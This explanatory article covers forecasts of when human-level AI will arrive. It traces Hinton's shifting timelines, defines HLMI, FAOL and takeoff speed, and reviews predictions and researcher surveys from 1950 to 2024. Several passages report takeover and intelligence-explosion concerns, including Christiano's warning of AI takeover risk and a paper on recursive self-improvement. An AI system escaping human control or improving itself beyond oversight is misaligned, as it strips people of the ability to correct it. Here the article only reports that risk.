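# Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, and the argument that the speed of progress is the greater cause for concern

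## What is being forecast, and what acceleration means

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most mental work. It has no agreed test. Since 1950, researchers, forecasters and members of the public have guessed when it will arrive, and in recent years many of the guesses have moved much closer to the present. Some people are more alarmed by the pace of progress behind this shift than by any particular arrival date.

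The best-known revision is Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. In 2023 he resigned from Google and began telling interviewers that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). He had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (The Decoder). His revised range is five to twenty years, according to Analytics India Magazine.

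Hinton's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive varied between interviews. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he told CBS in March 2023 that his estimate had been 20 to 50 years but was now 20 years or less, and he did not completely rule out five. Musto reported that Hinton told the American radio network NPR it was "maybe only five years away".

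Two things seem to have changed Hinton's mind. One was the progress he had watched. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he told The New York Times (2023). "Take the difference and propagate it forwards." The other was a new opinion of neural networks. He had long believed that they were inferior to the brain, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, and by 2023 he suspected that they might have the better way of learning. That change of opinion would have shortened his estimate even if progress had been slow.

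Hinton's more recent forecasts vary. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reported that in late May 2026 Hinton predicted AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade, but might take about twenty years to reach Einstein's level. In November, Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than us within ten years. He then went to lectures by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who studies how to keep AI under human control, and was frightened to hear that it might happen within 18 months. Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, quotes those remarks in Danish under a headline that has Hinton warning that AI will kill us in three years, but the quoted remarks don't include that claim. The three-year figure comes from Christiano, who told the lecture audience that there was "a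 high risk of an AI takeover" within that time, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton's own latest estimate is therefore about ten years, though he no longer sounds comfortable with it.

### Reading a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Hinton's "five to twenty years" is a loose one because he attached no probability to it, so we can't tell whether arrival in year 25 would have mildly surprised him or astonished him. He was more exact later, when Analytics India Magazine reported that he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would get smarter than us within 20 years. A full timeline is a probability distribution that gives the chance of arrival by each future year, and this later estimate supplies one point on it.

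The year at which that chance reaches 50% is the median year, the number that usually appears in headlines. A forecaster with a median of 2045 thinks the event is as likely to come after 2045, or never, as before it. Readers can easily mistake the median for the year in which the forecaster expects the event, but the single most likely year may be much earlier, since these distributions tend to have a long tail that extends into the next century.

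Suppose two forecasters share that median of 2045. A confident one gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2040 and 90% by 2050. An unsure one gives 10% by 2030 and 90% by 2110. The unsure forecaster therefore sees a one in ten chance of arrival by 2030, while the confident one sees almost none, and this difference matters to anyone who has to prepare.

This is why the 10% year deserves as much attention as the median. If the event could do great harm, a one in ten chance is enough reason to act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares the problem to defence planning, in which governments prepare for an attack on the scale of 9/11 even if they think one unlikely.

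The median of a forecast can move later simply because time passes. Suppose the unsure forecaster reaches the end of 2030 and human-level AI has not arrived. The 10% assigned to the years up to then is ruled out, and the remaining 90% is rescaled to 100%. Half of 90 is 45, so the new median falls where the old forecast had reached 10 + 45 = 55%, some years after 2045. The forecaster now gives a later date without having changed any belief about the technology, except that it did not arrive by 2030. Small delays like this are expected in a well-run forecast, so they are weak evidence that the original was foolish.

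Timelines come from individual researchers, company heads, large surveys, and superforecasters, whose past forecasts (mostly of near-term political and economic events) were unusually accurate.

### Which machine, exactly

A date means little until the forecaster has said what is supposed to arrive. Three terms do most of the work.

Surveys of AI researchers use two terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when, for every occupation, people could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than a human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the popular term and the least consistently defined. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work, in many different fields, which is close to the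 definition in OpenAI's founding charter. Musto defines it as the ability to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. Sarma and colleagues' definition sets a lower bar than either Musto's or HLMI.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast had a median year of 2047 for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and 2116 for FAOL, which is defined by occupations. The 69-year gap is puzzling. An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition concerns what machines could do, whether or not any employer has adopted them. A more likely explanation is that respondents picture something different when they think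 about whole jobs instead of tasks. Even within one definition, Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing the question differently shifts the forecast by ten to fifteen years.

Hinton's forecasts have the same problem. He was talking about "general purpose AI" on CBS, about machines smarter than people in The New York Times, and about mathematicians and Einstein in 2026. Many of his recent warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Presenting these figures as a single shrinking timeline mixes changes in his beliefs with changes in what he was forecasting.

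A forecast of human-level AI may refer to when it first exists in a laboratory, when businesses use it widely, or when it has transformed society. These stages could be years apart, so two people who disagree about "when AGI comes" may each be right about a different stage.

### Four meanings of acceleration

The word "acceleration" covers at least four claims, and evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

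A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every 12 months. After one year it is 2 hours, then 4, 8 and 16. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a physicist would call this acceleration. But this is steady exponential growth, because the growth rate stays at 100% a year and the doubling time stays at 12 months.

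Hinton's advice to propagate the difference is ambiguous. If the horizon has grown from 1 hour to 32 hours in five years, the difference is 31 hours, and adding it again gives 63 hours after another five years. This is the literal reading and the more cautious one. Carrying the ratio forward instead gives 32 × 32, or 1,024 hours.

Acceleration, in its stricter and more useful sense, means that the growth rate itself rises, so doubling times shrink. For example, the same one-hour AI might again take 12 months for its first doubling, but each later doubling would take three-quarters as long as the one before it.

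| Time horizon | Months needed, doubling time constant | Months needed, doubling time shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 12 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 24 | 21 |
| 8 hours | 36 | 28 |
| 16 hours | 48 | 33 |
| 32 hours | 60 | 37 |
| 64 hours | 72 | 39 |
| 1,024 hours | 120 | 45 |

The time needed for *n* doublings in the right-hand column is 48 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) months. This stays below 48 however large *n* becomes, so on paper the horizon grows without limit before the end of the fourth year. In practice, shortages of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, would prevent this. Still, the calculation shows why it matters so much which column better describes actual progress.

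It also shows why the question is hard to settle early. After two years, the steady AI has a horizon of 4 hours and the accelerating one a little over 5. Ordinary measurement error could hide a gap of that size.

Doubling is not meaningful for some measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model. Its scale has no natural zero, so twice the score does not mean twice the ability. Analysts instead look for a change in the number of points the best models gain each year.

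If a forecaster's median year stays the same, the remaining wait shrinks by one year every year. Often it has shrunk much faster. Between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys, the median for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, which shortened the wait by 14 years. Such jumps may only show that forecasters had misjudged how far away HLMI was, though people sometimes cite them as proof that AI is accelerating. Hinton's change of opinion about brains and neural networks, for example, was a large revision that doesn't require any change in the speed of progress. Progress could also speed up without changing the forecasts, if forecasters had already expected it to.

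One claim about acceleration is that AI causes it by speeding up AI research. AI systems write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the people building the next systems. In the extreme case, AI develops its own successor without human help, a stage that Kennedy (2026) calls recursive self-improvement in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Hinton told her in November 2026 that he thinks this stage is close. The feared result is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI at a growing rate.

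Help from AI with research does not necessarily make capabilities grow faster, though. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep the doubling time constant. Doubling times could also shrink without any help from AI, if companies spent more on chips and staff. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is therefore not a measure of how fast its models are improving.

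### Arrival date and takeoff speed

In the CBS interview of March 2023, the interviewer said some people feared AI "could take off very quickly" and asked Hinton whether that worried him. Hinton said it did, a bit, but most of his answer was about how many years away general purpose AI might be, rather than how fast it might progress.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The arrival date is when AI reaches human level. The two can vary independently. AI might reach human level in 2030 and take twenty years to move far beyond it, or reach it in 2050 and move far beyond it within six months. Someone who considered only the date would find the first case more alarming, even though the change is much slower.

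The arrival date and the speed of progress afterwards are partly linked, since AI that is good at AI research could bring forward the first and increase the second. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 paper in which Hinton and more than 20 other researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could squeeze years of progress into months or less. In October, Hinton said in a podcast interview that governments might have only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing if models keep improving quickly and start helping to build their successors, according to a Chinese write-up, *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026). He was estimating the time left to prepare, not predicting that superintelligence would arrive by 2028.

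The argument that speed is the greater worry starts from the fact that lawmakers, safety researchers, employers and workers adapt at their own pace, mostly after they have seen what a system can do. Slow progress gives them time to notice a problem and correct it before the next one, even if human-level AI comes early. When progress is fast, the warning and the harm may come almost together, and a late arrival date does not help much. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," Hinton and his co-authors wrote of the extreme case.

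## Predictions by individuals, 1950 to 2012

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made the oldest of the famous predictions. He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer in writing and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

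The standard Turing predicted falls well short of human-level AI. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, and the computer only has to reduce the success rate to 70%. Turing also specified a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes), roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer at the time. Home computers had that much by 2000, but no program could play the imitation game to Turing's standard. Large language models reached it in the 2020s, about 25 years later than he predicted.

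Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2000, people who did so could still expect disagreement. He presented both predictions as conjectures, and he thought conjectures did no harm as long as nobody confused them with proved facts.

### Ten years, twenty years, a generation

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, made bolder predictions in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The paper is the text of a banquet speech that Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. His fourth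 prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements", was so loose that it could hardly fail.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after many doublings of computing power, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints long passages of the speech. Simon had admitted that successful programs of the kind he meant were "still very few". His examples included one that proved theorems, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and one that designed small electric motors. He then predicted that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but gave no date.

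Simon never retracted the four predictions. Forty years later, in an email exchange with Rapaport titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often cite this from his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Muehlhauser, who checked the original texts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that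 depend on meeting face to face.

That context helps Simon less than it might seem to. Comparative advantage means being relatively least bad at something. People could keep those jobs even if machines were better at all of them, because the machines would be more valuable doing other work. Simon's forecast about jobs was therefore fairly modest, but his technical claim that machines would be able to do any of the work was bold and wrong.

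The British mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts between 1959 and 1970, and the last date was about 15 years later than the first. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years.

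Over eleven years, Good moved his central date about fifteen years later, and even his last range passed without an ultraintelligent machine. His guess about the method has held up better. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from experience through reinforcement, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained partly by reinforcement.

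Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", and that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was predicting this for the 1990s, and it did not happen by then.

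A prediction often attributed to Minsky comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers supposedly found this a bit wishful and estimated 15 years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot the article described, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

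Muehlhauser found plenty of other reasons to distrust Darrach. The article misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claims Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions, when the real machine could barely get down a straight corridor. Darrach's quotation of Minsky is best left out of any list of failed predictions, but Minsky's own account of what he believed in 1970 is hard to confirm. He said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest similar statement by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, when McCarthy gave the range as "five to 500 years" and said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project".

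Some of their contemporaries were more cautious. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers would first work in partnership, and that this period might last fifteen years, or "10 or 500". Most early papers in AI gave no forecast. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, which would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

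### The quiet years, and dates from hardware

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Several of the most prominent researchers did expect human-level AI within a few decades, but later writers have often exaggerated the hype. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered that the first forecasts had failed.

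The AI boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to one narrow job. One of them configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The businesses that paid for these programs mostly wanted narrow tools, and researchers were uneasy about the excitement. At a 1984 panel they warned of a coming "AI winter", a phrase that critics later used against them.

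Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts, only three of which were from between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they estimated the computing power of the human brain, extended the trend in computer hardware, and found the year in which hardware would match the brain.

The weak point of forecasts based on hardware is the estimate of the brain's computing power. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which might leave the machines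 short by a factor of ten billion. The two minorities' estimates therefore differed by a factor of as much as ten million. Even if Moravec was right about the brain, human-level AI would arrive with the hardware only if someone also knew what program to run on it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, also relied on the hardware trend but stated his prediction more carefully. The journalist Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvements to the human brain, so his prediction covers more than AI.

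Vinge's paper gives both a relative date and a fixed range, and the difference matters. He wrote that the event would occur "during the next thirty years", a period that ended in 2023, but his range of calendar years is still open. He kept that range unchanged in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a talk. He had also written that if the forecast failed, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up.

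The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the other prediction from this period whose date has not yet passed. He wrote that one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" was that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Whether this has already come true depends on the rules of the test. Chatbots can now pass Turing's five-minute version, but a long examination by expert judges would be much harder.

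### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature to build the database for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year for human-level AI. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with 50% probability, he used that year. If they had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Many cases required judgement, because a phrase such as "within thirty years", for example, could be a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong says he also counted his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207,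 which he no longer stood by.

Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts on AI have no special skill at predicting when it will arrive.

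They had reason to expect this before they looked at the data. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, whereas human-level AI will first arrive only once, and someone who predicts the date may wait decades to learn whether they were right. They also distinguished grind from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a known amount of work will take, but nobody knows how to estimate when a new idea will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for about 150 years, and few would have tried to guess when they would succeed. If human-level AI needs a new idea, extending a hardware trend won't predict when it will arrive.

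Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, but not whether the forecaster was an expert. Exactly 62 entries had the "expert authority" label. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had apparently misread the column. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each in both groups, while Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was classed as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert.

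Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general-purpose AI.

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Among these groups, the people trying to build general AI expected it soonest. They may know more than others, or they may have gone into the work because they were already optimists. The groups are too small to determine which explanation is right.

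Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the 95 entries became 65 after the group removed duplicates, survey averages, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and some predictions that weren't about general AI. The sample is still narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s, and interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. A member of that futurist circle co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the collection, and people with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

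Neither version of the data gave much support to the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lifetimes, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The theory also implies that older forecasters should predict shorter waits, but in the cleaned data the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

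### "Always twenty years away"

People often compress this history into one objection: experts have always said twenty years, so today's forecasts mean nothing.

In Armstrong's regrouped data, 36% of all predictions fit the premise that AI is 10 to 25 years away. Among AI researchers outside the AGI group, the figure was 27%, only slightly more than the 23% who put it more than 75 years away. Almost nobody in the collection published a date in the two decades after 1971, and in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected to wait more than fifty years. Vinge, unlike Good, did not keep pushing the date back. His outer limit was 37 years away when he named it and is now about four years away.

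The inference also has problems for those who did say twenty years. A forecaster in 1960 might think that each year has a 3.4% chance of bringing human-level AI, provided it hasn't come already. The forecaster's median would then be twenty years away, and it would still be twenty years away in 1980 and in 2000. That is the pattern ridiculed in the objection, yet it comes from a consistent view, which in 1960 implied a 25% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2000. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed. This is a weak defence, though, because a forecaster whose estimate never changes has apparently learned nothing from forty years of research.

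Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions resemble the full set of predictions. This doesn't show that recent predictions share the errors of older ones, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, forecasters split evenly between predicting human-level AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three batches of ten-year predictions have failed, along with two batches of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of all predictions. For the failures to resemble the full set, the earlier predictions must have differed from the later ones. The six oldest predictions in the cleaned data did differ, all giving waits below the overall median of 30 years. AI Impacts calculates that this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

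A handful of people in the 1950s and 1960s made the clearest error. They had programs that worked on small, tidy problems and assumed that the same methods would work on large, messy ones. Many of them also believed that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to find the report unconvincing but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. A modern forecast deserves suspicion if it makes the same leap from an easy test to general ability, but the failures of the 1960s can't show whether it does. That depends on the evidence behind the forecast. Conversable Economist acknowledged in 2020 that overoptimism in 1957 "does not prove that similar optimism at present would be without foundation".

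The history of these forecasts justifies wide error bars. Armstrong and Sotala recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any timeline, and their reasons still hold despite the spreadsheet error, since feedback on these forecasts is still slow and experts still disagree by decades. But wider error bars can also raise the chance of an early arrival, so someone who believes experts can't date human-level AI isn't justified in being confident that it is far away.

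Forecasts from people who volunteer a date deserve some suspicion, because a person with a startling forecast has more reason to publish than one who expects little to happen for sixty years. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates, and the difference was on the order of a decade.

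## Surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date. It should therefore give a fairer sample than a collection of published predictions, unless the organisers mostly ask people who already care about the question, as happened in several early surveys. Later organisers chose respondents by a neutral rule but ran into another problem, which is that researchers' forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded.

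### From 67 computer scientists to 2,778

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take to produce a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". According to AI Impacts' list of 20 surveys, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, updated until 2024), fewer than a third expected this by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later. The median answer was 50 years. Five years earlier Minsky had written that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation, so his colleagues as a group were much more cautious than he was.

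The next survey dates from 2005, and for some years afterwards the results depended on which conference was surveyed. In 2006, a broad mix of academics and students at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI gave a median estimate of more than fifty years until computers could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test. Passing the test is an easier target, but the second group may also have been more optimistic because they had chosen to attend a meeting about building general AI.

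For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups' medians for a 50% chance fell between 2040 and 2050, and the whole sample's median for a 90% chance was about 2075. AI Impacts records 72 replies from a conference on general AI (a 65% response rate), 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (49%), 29 from a list of the 100 top AI researchers (29%) and 26 from the Greek association for AI (10%). More than 40% of the answers therefore came from the general AI conference, whose attendees had the strongest reasons for optimism.

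In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues used a simpler rule to choose whom to survey. They wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. The survey asked about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Müller and Bostrom had already used the term HLMI, but the 2016 definition is much more demanding because it covers every task, not just most professions. The median year was 2061 for HLMI and 2136 for FAOL.

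Other teams soon got similar results. In 2017 Toby Walsh found a median forecast of 2061 among 200 AI experts, 2065 among 101 robotics experts, and 2039 among 548 non-experts. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues got a median of 2074 from 164 people at three conferences in 2018. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues again surveyed researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, and found a median of about 2060 from 524 replies (a 20% response rate). They also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, whose median moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was too small for the change to mean much.

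Grace's group repeated its survey in the summer of 2022. The median date researchers gave for human-level AI was 2060, only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey, despite six years of progress in AI.

In October 2023 the group widened the invitation to authors from six publication venues and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

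| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10–65% by group | about 2022 | 2040–2050 by group | about 2075 |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Walsh, 2017 (AI experts) | 200 | – | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | 164 | – | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| Zhang, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
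| Grace, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| Grace, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The most likely cause of the jump is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain it, because about 58% of the respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the 2022 survey, and their opinions were very similar to the other respondents'.

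Grace and colleagues also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, and these forecasts moved surprisingly little. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the expected date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates than they did then. Perhaps researchers had come to think that less work would remain once machines could do these tasks. Or perhaps answers about human-level AI partly reflect the mood of the field, which was excited in October 2023.

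AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 people took part, and that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Because of the delay, people kept quoting the 2023 figures, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Expert panels that periodically answer new questions give more up-to-date numbers.

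### How the answers become one curve

In the 2023 survey, each respondent typed three numbers into text boxes. Grace and colleagues used three steps to turn these numbers into probability curves, which the respondents never saw.

The analysis began with three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

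Next, they fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three points. The fitted curve gives that person's implied probability for every future year, including years the survey didn't ask about.

Finally, they averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. These averages form the combined curve, and the year it crosses 50% is the median year in the headlines.

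Two hypothetical respondents illustrate the effect of averaging. The first gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. The second gives the same probabilities for 25, 80 and 185 years. Both sets of answers closely fit gamma curves of the form 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*)e^(−*t*/*θ*), where *t* is the number of years from now and *θ* is about 6 for the first respondent and 48 for the second.

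| Years from now | Near respondent | Far respondent | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 24 | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99% | 28% | 64% |
| 80 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 143 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years, but the respondent with the earlier forecast is almost sure that it will have arrived by then, and the other is almost sure that it won't have. This combined median is also well short of 45 years, the midpoint between the two respondents' medians.

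The early part of the combined curve comes almost entirely from the near respondent, and the late part from the far one. The same thing happens with the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023. The 10% chance by 2027 is an average, raised by respondents who thought HLMI was very close. The typical respondent reached 10% a little later, five or ten years after the survey, depending on which version of the question they received. The combined curve doesn't reach 90% until 2186 because other respondents thought HLMI was unlikely to arrive for a very long time, if ever.

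Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work well because there is no limit to how many years a respondent can give. Among respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

### The same answers, analysed differently

Each of those steps involves a choice. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much the choices matter.

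A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and some individual fits were very poor. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Tom Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast barely changed, apparently because most of the original fits were good enough.

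The choice of average matters more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, so that a person who answers 0% counts for no more than one who answers slightly below the middle. This lowers the combined probability in the early years, when a minority of very high answers pulls up the mean, and raises it in the later years, when a minority of very low answers pulls it down. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, and chose the median mainly because it is mathematically convenient, giving the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

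The largest change was to combine the answers on HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight, into one forecast.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 as the median for FAOL, slightly different from the published 2116.)

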